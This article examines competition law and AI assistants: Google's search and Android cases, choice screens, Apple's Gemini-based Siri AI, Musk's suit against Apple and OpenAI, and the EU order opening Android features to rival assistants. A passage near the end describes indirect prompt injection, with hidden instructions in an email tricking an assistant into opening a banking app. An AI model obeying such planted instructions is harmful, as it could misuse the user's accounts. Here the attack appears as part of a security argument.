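Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The U.S. Department of Justice had announced the 2025 order as a win, but by July 2026 its lawyers were asking the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want Google banned from paying for defaults on phones. Otherwise, they argue, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

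Google wants the whole case thrown out, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). It says it won the contracts by being better. Mehta agreed that Google was better, so the appeal will probably depend on whether a company with the best product can still break the law by paying partners to carry nothing else.

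The two sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision would normally come some months later.

### The EU's €4.125 billion Android fine

The EU case is older and has ended. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.343 billion for three kinds of contract with phone makers and carriers. Phone makers who wanted the Play Store had to preinstall Google Search and Chrome. Those who wanted to preinstall Search and the Play Store had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google shared advertising revenue with some phone makers and carriers only if they kept rival search engines off an agreed range of devices.

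In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the finding on Google's revenue share deals and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal and confirmed that amount. What remained of the EU case concerned the preinstallation conditions and the restrictions on other versions of Android, whereas in the US case revenue share for exclusivity was central to Google's liability. The payments still counted against Google in the EU, since the judges could treat them as part of the economic context of the other contracts.

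The judgment matters for later cases mainly because it limits what the Commission has to prove. According to *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, regulators don't always have to work out what would have happened without the contracts, or show that the conduct could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google. PPC Land considers the rejection of that efficiency test more important than the fine. Any regulator would find the test hard to meet in search, because a rival that has never had many users is unlikely to be as efficient as Google.

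The judges also accepted that people have a "status quo bias" toward preinstalled apps, and found that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained what people did. Allcott and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their model, removing every obstacle to switching would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, so quality and preference explain much of Google's share but not all of it.

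Google has no further appeal against its Android antitrust fine, but it still says that Android gives people choice, according to *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* (Horne, 2026).

### What choice screens have achieved

Choice screens, which ask users to pick a provider from a list, are the most common response to defaults. Google began showing them on Android phones in Europe after the European Commission's 2018 decision. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that the European measures cut Google's search share by less than one percentage point, while measures in Russia and Turkey cut it by more than 10 points each.

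The design explains part of the difference. The first European screen, introduced in April 2019, appeared when people opened the Play Store after an update and offered search and browser apps in addition to those already installed, as Decarolis and colleagues describe. People could add another search engine and keep using Google as before. A later version made search companies pay for a place on the list. Competition also matters, because Russians had Yandex, a large local search engine they already knew, while most Europeans were choosing between Google and search engines they had barely heard of.

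The search company DuckDuckGo expected a much larger effect after testing its own choice menu on 9,000 people. Its *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* predicted that Google's mobile share would fall by 20% in the US, 22% in the UK and 16% in Australia if every smartphone user saw such a menu. The gap between this forecast and the European outcome isn't very surprising, because DuckDuckGo had an obvious interest in the result and people can easily pick an unfamiliar search engine in a test when they don't have to live with the choice.

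Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones in the EU. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared daily use of Mozilla's Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 countries outside the EU. They estimate that, from 15 months after the rule took effect, use of Firefox was 113% higher on iOS and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

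They attribute the gap between the two systems to the rollout. Apple showed the screen to existing users when they opened Safari, and again after a later update if Safari was still the default. The second version removed the "Not Now" button. On Android the screen appeared mainly on new or reset phones, so most people didn't see it until they replaced their phone. They roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33–68% among Android users who saw one.

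These results need some caution because two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which also supplied the data. The data cover only Firefox, so they don't show which browsers lost users or how much Chrome and Safari lost overall. Anything else that drew Europeans to Firefox after March 2024 would also count as an effect of the screens. Firefox had far fewer users on iOS than on Android, so the difference between the two in people gained is smaller than the percentages suggest. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people who choose Firefox on one of these screens are five times as likely to stay, though people who deliberately pick a browser would probably stay longer anyway.

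The browser study appeared after Mehta had rejected choice screens. It weakens the claim that choice screens don't work, though not necessarily for search. Assistants may be closer to browsers than to search engines. Many people already know ChatGPT, so unfamiliarity would be less of an obstacle on a choice screen for assistants than it was for Bing.

On an iPhone with a recent version of iOS, a newly downloaded browser picked on a choice screen replaces Safari in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome stays there even after the user picks another browser. An assistant choice screen would have the same weakness if the chosen assistant became the default but Gemini kept the wake-word chip and the ability to operate other apps.

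## Apple's choice of Google's model for Siri AI

Google has paid Apple for well over a decade to be the iPhone's default search engine. In 2026 Apple also became Google's customer, for help with the models behind Siri AI. People who use Siri AI deal only with Apple and rely on its privacy promises, and they could use the assistant for months without learning that Google had a part in it.

### From the question to the answer

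Suppose Tom can't remember which restaurant Maya recommended. He holds the side button and asks Siri AI for its name and whether it opens on Mondays. Finding a recommendation in a friend's message is one of the examples Apple (2026) gave when it announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026.

A component called the system orchestrator coordinates the work. To find Maya's messages, it uses the Spotlight index, the catalog behind the iPhone's search feature. The index covers messages, emails, photos and any apps from other companies whose developers have connected them to Spotlight. To do something in an app, such as adding a recipe to Notes, the orchestrator uses what Apple calls the App Toolbox. According to Apple, the index and the toolbox work entirely on the phone.

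A model then reads Tom's question and the search results and writes the reply. Some of Apple's models run on the phone and others on servers. Apple didn't explain in its announcement how the system divides requests between them, but the basic phone model is small, so harder questions presumably go to a server. Maya's messages don't include the opening hours, so Siri AI has to look those up on the web. Tom gets one reply that combines what Maya wrote with information from a website.

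If Tom has a message open, he can ask Siri about what is on his screen. In Apple's example, someone gets a text about a potluck dinner and asks Siri for ideas about what to bring.

Siri AI's writing help uses more personal data than people might expect. In Mail and Messages, it can match how a user normally writes to each recipient, including the punctuation. If someone usually sends their manager short bullet points, Siri will write short bullet points too, so it has to draw on earlier messages to that manager. Siri also proofreads as people type, without being asked, even in most apps from other companies.

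Apple released Siri AI as a beta on 14 September 2026 for devices set to English and added more languages on 26 October. It left out iPhones in the EU, and also left out China while it dealt with regulators there. In early testing, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), the assistant could answer complex questions, which the old Siri was notoriously bad at.

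### What leaves the phone

Apple's larger models run on servers that use Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that when these servers handle a request, they do not store the user's personal data or make it accessible to Apple "or anyone else", which would include Google.

The index stays on the phone, but this promise still allows personal data to leave it, because a server model can't write about Maya's messages unless the relevant ones reach the server. The promise also doesn't cover a person's conversation history with Siri, which Apple syncs between devices through iCloud so that people can return to old conversations.

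Apple says outside experts can verify its promise. It publishes the software that runs on the servers, and it designed its devices to send requests only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they run a published version. This is much stronger than an ordinary privacy policy because Apple would have to change software that other people can inspect to break its word, but it still depends on someone inspecting that software.

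This arrangement is better for Tom than Gemini's default, under which Google keeps conversations for 18 months and trains on them. It's also better for Maya, whose texts may go to a server without her knowledge. Apple can be strict because it makes most of its money from hardware and doesn't need to learn much from what people ask.

### What Apple has confirmed about Google

Apple's announcement of Siri AI does not mention Google. A companion release from the same day mentions it in one sentence, which describes Apple's new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models" (Apple, 2026). Apple did not publish a price or size for the largest of them.

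The Keyword summarizes reports from Bloomberg and others that the cloud part of Siri AI runs on a Gemini model customized for Apple. The model reportedly has about 1.2 trillion parameters, and Apple reportedly pays around $1 billion a year for it under a multi-year license. If the reported size is right, the model has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest model Apple runs on a phone.

Engadget instead writes that Apple used Gemini models to train the models behind Siri AI. Apple's sentence fits either account, but they differ in how much Apple would depend on Google. A company can train its own model on examples produced by a stronger one, then run its own model without the supplier. If Apple runs a customized Gemini, it will need Google again whenever it wants a better version.

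Siri AI is not a renamed Gemini app, a distinction that iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own ‘Siri Replacement’* drew before the launch. People don't need a Google account to use Siri AI, and Gemini settings such as Keep Activity don't affect it.

### The Siri that Apple advertised in 2024

Apple probably turned to Google in part because it was late. It first presented a Siri that understood personal context and could act in apps in June 2024, and advertised it with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it said the features would take longer. Siri AI finally delivered what Apple had promised, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, but that was 27 months after the first announcement.

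Buyers sued over the advertising, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle. The settlement doesn't establish that the ads were misleading, but the complaint is easy to understand. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri paid in full in 2024, and by September 2026 may have been thinking about replacing the phone. Their harm was also easier to show than that of the Gmail users whose lawsuit over Gemini failed, because courts know how to measure the loss from overpaying for a phone.

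The $250 million settlement is about a quarter of what Apple reportedly pays Google each year. That seems a fairly modest cost for advertising an assistant two years before it existed, so the settlement may do little to discourage other phone companies from announcing AI features early.

### What is left for ChatGPT

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would build ChatGPT into its operating systems. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people on iOS 26 could use ChatGPT instead of Apple's own tools in Siri, Writing Tools and Image Playground, Apple's image generator. Apple improved its own version of all three in iOS 27, which left fewer gaps for ChatGPT to fill. Siri AI answers general questions from the web and writes drafts from scratch, and Image Playground can make photorealistic pictures.

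ChatGPT remains available, but people have to set it up. OpenAI tells Siri AI users to open the Siri settings, choose "Set Up Extensions", select ChatGPT and turn on "Use Extension". ChatGPT then receives the user's requests, any attachments they choose to share and limited information needed to process the request. If they sign in, their ChatGPT account settings and OpenAI's privacy policies apply. The Siri app opens on Siri each time, though users can switch to ChatGPT there.

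Apple's extensions let other companies' assistants answer through Siri. In the weeks before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that any provider could add support, so that people could pick Claude or Gemini. Apple did not mention this at its June conference, as Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* pointed out. Code in iOS 27 suggested that Claude might appear. ChatGPT is the only extension with published setup instructions, and the evidence for the others is limited to press reports and unreleased code.

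Even in the fuller version, Siri would have remained the phone's main assistant. iDrop News expected other models to answer inside the Siri interface, perhaps each with its own voice, and did not expect anyone outside Japan to be able to replace Siri as the phone's voice assistant. The side button, "Hey Siri" and the swipe from the top of the screen still open Siri. MacRumors also notes that other chatbots can't search Mail, Messages and Photos as Siri AI can. If Tom wants ChatGPT to tell him which restaurant Maya recommended, he first has to find her message, which already contains the answer, and share it.

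Apple has a reasonable privacy argument for limiting chatbots' access to messages. If every chatbot could search Tom's messages, Maya's texts to him would end up with companies that made her no promises and might train on them. But Tom can already share individual messages with ChatGPT, and Apple could let him grant wider access after a clear warning, as phones do when an app asks for contacts or location.

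### Money flowing the other way

Apple and Google now have two large arrangements, and they work in opposite directions.

| | Google Search in Safari | Model for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Google gives Apple a share of its ad revenue | Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year |
| Whose product the user sees | Google's | Apple's |
| Who receives the question | Google | Apple's system, which Apple says doesn't store it |
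| What Google gets | Searches, data and advertising revenue | A fee |

In 2021, Google paid its search partners about 26 times the reported annual price of the model it sells as a component of Siri AI. If 250 million people used Siri AI (an invented figure), that $1 billion price would come to $4 per person per year.

Apple seems to gain the most. People keep starting with Siri, and Apple could change its supplier without users having to learn a new product. The assistant also gives owners of older iPhones a reason to upgrade. Apple can also charge heavy users. Some AI features, including image generation, have daily limits because they depend on server models, and most subscriptions to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, raise those limits. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to ChatGPT subscriptions.

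The reported fee is well under 1% of the revenue of Google's parent company. Google's new position probably matters more to it, because Gemini is the built-in assistant on Android and Google's technology now also supports the one on the iPhone. But on the iPhone Google gets no brand recognition and, if Apple keeps its promise, no data. It may also lose searches. When Siri AI tells Tom that Olmo is closed on Mondays, Google can't show him an ad on a results page, and Apple loses its share of that ad revenue. Google may have reasoned that Siri would answer such questions even if Apple chose another company's model.

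OpenAI had the only outside chatbot built into the iPhone, but it has lost ground now that Apple pays Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, for the technology behind Siri. Apple and OpenAI are also in court over trade secrets, with a trial set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

The direction of payment changes the competition argument. The court in the search case objected to exclusive contracts and to the data advantage they gave Google. Nobody has shown that Apple's contract with Google excludes other model suppliers, and if Apple's servers store nothing, Google can't learn from what iPhone owners ask. A supplier that lost to Google in 2026 can try again when the contract ends. The 2025 US remedies limit how Google can buy placement for its own apps, which is a different kind of deal from supplying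 a model to Apple.

There are still two reasons for some concern. The first is that Google pays Apple far more for search than Apple reportedly pays for the model, so each has a strong reason to keep the other happy. A rival such as Anthropic could match Google's model on quality and price and still have no search revenue to offer Apple. Nothing public shows that Apple and Google linked the two deals, but a regulator would want to ask whether they did.

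The second concern is that asking another assistant helps less if models derived from Gemini write the answers on both iPhones and Android phones, since they may tend to leave out the same restaurants. The strength of this effect depends on how much Apple changed the model and which web pages each assistant reads, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Choosing a supplier as ordinary business

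Apple has a good defense for choosing Google's model for Siri on its users' behalf, as long as it remains free to buy from other companies. Phone makers also buy screens, camera sensors and memory chips from other companies, and nobody expects the phone's owner to choose the supplier. The phone maker puts its own name on the product and answers for the result.

The comparison to buying a camera sensor works less well for ChatGPT. When Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone, it put another company's consumer product in front of its customers under that company's name, and let them sign in to their accounts with that company. This is closer to a default placement, and it led to a lawsuit.

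### X Corp. v. Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's social media company X Corp. and AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI for billions of dollars in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. According to their *Complaint* (2025), Apple had 65% of the smartphone market and OpenAI had at least 80% of the market for AI chatbots, while Grok had no more than a few percent.

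They argued that ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone, so it alone received the prompts that people typed or spoke into the phone's own features. More prompts help a company improve its model, and a better model attracts more users, so rivals fall further behind. They said some of those rivals would otherwise have grown into "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, payments and shopping and work on any phone. A person who relied on a super app could easily leave the iPhone, so on this account Apple protected its own monopoly by protecting OpenAI's. They also accused Apple of pushing competing chatbots down its App Store rankings and taking too long to review them.

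The claim about prompts is weaker than it looks. Apple said when it announced the integration that OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT without an account, and OpenAI can't train on requests it doesn't keep. The claim about super apps has a bigger problem. ChatGPT was surely the chatbot most likely to make people less dependent on their iPhones, and Apple had just built it into the operating system, which seems unlikely if Apple was trying to hold off super apps.

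The complaint's argument about placement is stronger. iPhone owners could always download Grok, but a downloaded app can't appear inside Siri, and people often use whatever is already there. The complaint also quotes an OpenAI strategy document, "users should be able to pick their AI assistant", which is awkward for OpenAI because it benefited when they couldn't.

*xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple and OpenAI said the arrangement was never exclusive, and that OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a pattern of harassment by Musk, one of its founders. Apple also argued that companies may lawfully choose a preferred partner, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Musk’s Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*. That is generally right in US law, which rarely forces a company to deal with everyone. The exceptions mostly concern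 exclusive contracts that close a large part of a market to rivals, so much depended on whether the deal was exclusive in practice, whatever the contract called it.

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in late 2025. His order was brief, and he said it was not a judgment on the merits, according to CTV News. He placed the trial on a four-week docket beginning on 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025).

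On 14 September 2026, the day Apple released Siri AI, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple. The filing gave no reason, and the companies said they would continue against OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The next day OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement terms, arguing that they might undermine the rest of the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had agreed to give Grok a place on the iPhone, for example, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI had shut Grok out. The court refused, holding that the confidential settlement wasn't relevant to the claims against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

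The settlement means this case will produce no ruling on whether Apple itself may favor one chatbot in its operating system. EU law could address the question more directly, because the Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate. In March 2026 European broadcasters asked the Commission to apply the act to assistants including Siri. Constantin notes that by mid-September the Commission had not designated any assistant in that category.

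### United States v. Apple

The US government's case against Apple predates Apple Intelligence and isn't about chatbots. The Justice Department and a group of states filed it in New Jersey in March 2024, alleging that Apple maintains a smartphone monopoly by limiting what other companies' products can do on the iPhone. Their five main examples are super apps, cloud gaming, messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets. In June 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

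The government argues that Apple reserves system features for its own products, for example by limiting the iPhone's tap-to-pay hardware to its own wallet, so that people don't come to depend on products that would work just as well on another phone. An assistant that had access to Tom's messages and calendar and worked the same way on Android would be such a product. Siri AI, by contrast, makes it harder for him to leave the iPhone, because his conversation history syncs only between Apple devices.

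If the government wins, a court could order Apple to open some of these features, but might well limit the order to the products the government named. Apple says its restrictions protect security and privacy, and it can also argue that US law rarely requires companies to share what they build with competitors.

The government's complaint about what Apple keeps from everyone else has more to do with Tom's choices than X Corp.'s objection to the company Apple picked. If he could let any assistant search his messages and open with the side button, it would matter much less to him whose model Apple had bought for Siri.

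## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants in the EU the same access to 11 Android features that its own AI has, with deadlines that run to August 2028. Apple reserves this kind of access on the iPhone for Siri.

### Interoperability as a legal duty

The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which covers companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for an operating system. Such a company must let other firms' services work with the same hardware and software features that its own services use, free of charge. The law calls this "effective interoperability", and the word "effective" matters because a rival gains little from a connection that is slow or hard to find in the settings. Google may limit access only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate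 to protect the system's integrity, and it must justify them.

In the US search case, the government first had to prove that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and Judge Mehta still refused to ban self-preferencing. The DMA has required Google to open Android to rivals since 7 March 2024, and nobody has to show that a particular rival was harmed.

Article 6(7) doesn't mention wake words or screen automation, so Google and the Commission could disagree about almost every detail. A specification decision settles such questions. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company draft measures within three months, takes comments from outsiders and adopts binding measures within six months, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. The Commission kept to this timetable in case DMA.100220, opening proceedings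 on 27 January 2026, publishing its draft on 27 April, closing comments on 13 May and issuing the final decision on 16 July.

A specification decision sets out how a company must comply and carries no fine. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the DMA that same month, but in other cases (Houthoff, *Google fined*, 2026). It hasn't accused Google of violating these requirements, according to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026), although Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) treated the April draft as a finding that Google had broken the law.

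Sood is right about the law, since specification proceedings don't assess whether a company has complied. But more than two years after the duty to share these features took effect, the Commission described many of them as almost exclusively available to Gemini, so Daring Fireball's reading is understandable. If Google doesn't carry out the measures, the Commission can open a separate non-compliance case, which can end in a fine.

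### The 11 features and what rivals lacked

The Commission sorts the features into four groups, which follow the steps an assistant takes to complete a task. For five of the features, Google may require a rival to pass a certification first.

| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current app and receive what is on the screen | No |
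| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that the user's apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and similar signals to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
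| Actions | Structured integration | Call functions that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings and control media | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in on-device models | Use Gemini Nano and other models that are part of Android | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Install and run models on the same terms as Google's | No |
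| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google had kept both the long press and wake words for itself. Under the order, it can no longer reserve the long press for its own tools, such as Circle to Search. Rivals can also register their own wake words on the dedicated chip, and these must work even when the phone is on standby or saving battery.

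Under the EU order, Google is no longer allowed to limit AppSearch, Android's central store of app data, to the phone's default assistant. A user could keep Gemini as the default and still let ChatGPT look up a flight number. Rival assistants will see only data that both the app and the user have agreed to share.

The third group contains the largest gap. Gemini could call functions that developers offer through a system named App Functions and operate other apps through one named Computer Control, but rivals could use neither system. Rivals will also be able to work with eight of Google's own apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. The April draft also named Google Photos, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, but the European Commission omits it from its list for the final decision.

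Accounts of the fourth group differ a little. Scott Morton writes that Google reserved AICore, the system service that hosts Gemini Nano, for its own services. The Commission says outside developers could already use the built-in models but had no guarantee of equal performance. Both are probably right, if outsiders could send requests to Google's models but couldn't install their own alongside them. An assistant that can't run a model efficiently on the phone has to send more of its work to a server.

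### Why one gap is enough

Suppose Tom is driving and asks a rival assistant to book a table for two on Friday at the restaurant Maya recommended. The assistant has to hear him while the display shows a map, find Maya's message, make the booking in another app, and keep running in the background until it has finished. If it can't hear him, he has to pull over and unlock the phone. If it can't read the message, it has to ask him for the restaurant's name, which he has forgotten. If it can't use the booking app, it can suggest Olmo, but he has to book the table himself. If Android stops it halfway through, he may arrive on Friday and find he has no booking.

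Small disadvantages also add up, since an assistant that managed each of the four steps nine times in ten would complete the whole booking only about two times in three. A rival could therefore have a better model than Google's and still be the worse assistant. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, argues that competition on quality becomes unrealistic if a rival falls behind at any single stage.

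The claim is true of tasks like Tom's but not of everything people ask an assistant to do. Drafting a letter or explaining a medical term needs none of the 11 features, and Google says tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. The order matters for tasks that depend on the phone, and these are a growing part of an assistant's work as assistants do more things for people.

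The same commentator counts 12 of the 13 features in the April draft as part of the final decision. ICLE, a US law and economics research center, also counts 13 in the draft. The difference is mostly in how features are grouped. The draft listed access to Google's own apps as a separate feature, and the commentator still does, but the Commission now includes it in structured integration. The draft also listed proactive suggestions separately. The commentator treats them as dropped, but the Commission describes them as part of context-aware intelligence.

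### What "equally effective" means

The Commission added general rules because Google could open every listed feature and still do it badly. Google must open the features free of charge on all Android phones, including those from other makers, and what it offers rivals must be as effective as what it uses itself. It can't add extra steps or awkward settings for users who choose a rival, and it must provide documentation and testing. When it adds a function to one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

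Scott Morton attributes the detail to experience with earlier remedies, in which platforms defeated users' choices with permissions and warnings. The same concern applies to consent screens, which the draft required to be no more burdensome for rivals than for Google's own services. But Gemini already has the Google app's permissions, while a new assistant has to ask for everything on its first day. Google could make the two equal by asking users for fewer consents for rivals or more for Gemini. The second would do more for users because it would give them a fresh choice about Gemini too.

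Equal speed will be hard to check. The Commission's 2025 decision on Apple set numerical targets for one Wi-Fi feature, but *All for One, and One for None* found no comparable figures for wake words in the Android draft. It also cites research finding that when several AI models compete for the same chip, the delays fall mainly on low-priority tasks, and outsiders struggle to tell whether the system's rules or the hardware caused them. If ChatGPT responds more slowly than Gemini, regulators may therefore be unable to tell why.

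The wake-word chip's small memory raises a similar problem. The draft let the chip's capacity limit how many wake words could run at once and set no minimum. The Commission also says its measures don't oblige phone makers to add hardware, so a cheap phone without the chip won't gain a wake word.

### The deadlines

Google must include most of the measures in Android 18 and have them in place by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. Until then, users may have to choose between "Hey Google" and a rival's wake word.

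The draft had set 1 January 2027 for most features. The extra seven months probably reflect Google's objections that the work would take longer, but they also prolong Gemini's advantage. Google withdrew Assistant in September 2026, so by the new deadline Gemini will have been the only assistant with full access to the system for almost a year, and people who get used to it in that time will have less reason to look for another. Phones that never receive Android 18 presumably won't get the new access, so some owners will have to wait until they replace their phone. European browser choice screens spread slowly on Android for much the same reason.

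### Certification for the five most sensitive features

The five features that may require certification give an assistant much of its information about the user's life and nearly all of its ability to act on the phone. Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but not commercial ones.

Google must publish draft terms for comment by 1 February 2027. By 1 May 2027 it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications, and each assessment must be complete within four weeks. A company that applied on the first day and passed would have its certificate by the end of May, two months before the features have to open, but one that failed once could easily miss that date.

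According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions can require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers of software that acts on its own. Applicants may also have to show that they keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. Independent certifiers can also assess assistants, but Google approves those certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously harm users.

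### The criticism that Google keeps the gate

The commentator mainly objects that Google will help decide which of its competitors may compete with it. The Commission can test whether a function responds to a request, but "hardened" has no agreed measure, so it would need expert judgment to decide whether Google applied that condition fairly. The commentator also worries about the power to suspend, because Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have sometimes blocked legitimate ones.

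The commentator also sees a contradiction with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which covered connected devices such as headphones and watches. In that decision, the Commission held that the choice of who benefits from interoperability "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It said that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as grounds for refusing access but had accepted only the integrity of the system. It also rejected trust as a criterion, since only the gatekeeper can say whom it trusts. Several of the conditions for assistants come close to testing whether Google can trust the applicant.

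The most likely explanation, which the commentator also suggests, is that the Commission thinks assistants carry a different kind of risk. That seems right. A badly made pair of headphones might leak a conversation, but an assistant with screen automation can open a banking app, and someone can trick it into doing so by hiding instructions in an email that it reads for its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it can happen even if the assistant's maker is honest.

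A different risk explains why an assistant should have to pass a test, but not why Google should have so much say over it. The Commission could have left certification entirely to independent bodies, or reserved appeals for one that Google doesn't appoint. Its choice is defensible on practical grounds, because Google knows Android's weaknesses best and will see attacks first. Scott Morton, who strongly supports the order, also accepted that Google could use eligibility criteria to keep out companies that behave irresponsibly. Whether the arrangement works will depend mostly on how specific the February draft is. A condition such as "resists these 500 known attacks" would leave Google little discretion, especially if Gemini has to pass the same test.

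The commentator's objections to the reporting rules have had less attention but may matter as much. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. Now it must do so only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. Rivals, who would have been best placed to spot problems early, will see less. The Commission also replaced some duties to open particular APIs (the documented calls through which one program uses another) with duties to provide an ability. For the wake-word chip, for example, Google must give rivals "the ability to enrol a sound model", by any technical means.

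The commentator is right that outsiders can test a published API more easily than a general ability, but a detailed list of APIs can go out of date within one Android release, and a company can provide every listed API and still make the result useless. The commentator's worry about staffing is harder to answer, because if the Commission has to judge results, it needs people who can measure them on many models of phone. Google has previously blamed phone makers for the late arrival of choice screens on some devices, and it might blame them again, although the Commission has made Google responsible for implementing these features.

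### Google's security objections

Google criticized the decision the day it came out, warning that giving outside apps deep permissions would bypass Android's safety guardrails (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google makes its fullest case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), a post by two of the people who run Android security. They welcome the certification process but argue that the measures weaken it in three ways.

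Their first complaint is that certification doesn't cover ambient data. They say that any app, however poorly vetted, could get continuous and hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is what makers of spyware want. The Commission, however, says rivals get the same access as Google, under the same conditions for user consent and awareness. If those conditions include a visible sign that the microphone is on, the access wouldn't be hidden. Even so, Google has a good point, because an app that listens all day can do a lot of harm without touching another app. It is also odd that changing the display brightness can require a certificate but getting a constant feed from the microphone can't.

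The second complaint is that users must be able to bypass certification and give any app even screen automation. Scammers already phone people and talk them into installing software and granting permissions, so they would surely try to exploit this. The bypass also weakens the other side's criticism, because an assistant that Google refused to certify could still reach users who insisted on it. How much either side should worry depends on the warning users see before they bypass certification, since a frightening one would protect people from scammers but also put them off a legitimate rival.

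Third, Kleidermacher and Liderman object that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without oversight by Google or the phone's maker. This seems to conflict with the powers that the Wolters Kluwer commentator lists, which include approving the certifiers and revoking certificates. Google may mean that it has no part in individual assessments. It wants advice from outside experts but wants to make the final decisions itself, which is the arrangement that would worry its competitors most.

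The post also cites $442 billion in worldwide scam losses in a year and a steep rise in fraud that uses AI. These figures show that phone fraud is a serious problem, but the fraud happened without the new measures, so they don't show how much fraud the measures would add. Twelve outside experts signed the post, several from testing and certification companies. They endorsed only Google's call to consult security professionals, which is much milder than the rest of the post.

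DEKRA, a German testing company, argues in a post signed by its cybersecurity director that the DMA directly conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that requires makers of digital products to build in security from the start. In DEKRA's view, the DMA opens powerful functions to outside assistants, while the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to minimize a device's exposure. The Commission answers that the security and privacy laws still apply to everyone, including the new assistants. Apple (2026) also told the Commission in May that the draft conflicted with EU cybersecurity rules and risked accidental audio recording. Apple has a stake in the outcome, because Article 6(7) also covers iOS and is at the center of Apple's own dispute with the Commission over Siri AI.

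Prompt injection threatens Gemini too, so it can't by itself justify reserving access for Gemini. Google can fairly say that it has more to lose than a small developer if an assistant on Android empties someone's bank account. That is a reason to set strict conditions and apply them to Google too.

These arguments leave out Maya. The order makes it harder for her to know who has the messages she sent Tom, because he and his messaging app can agree to share them with several assistants at once.

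### Legal objections and the option of removing features

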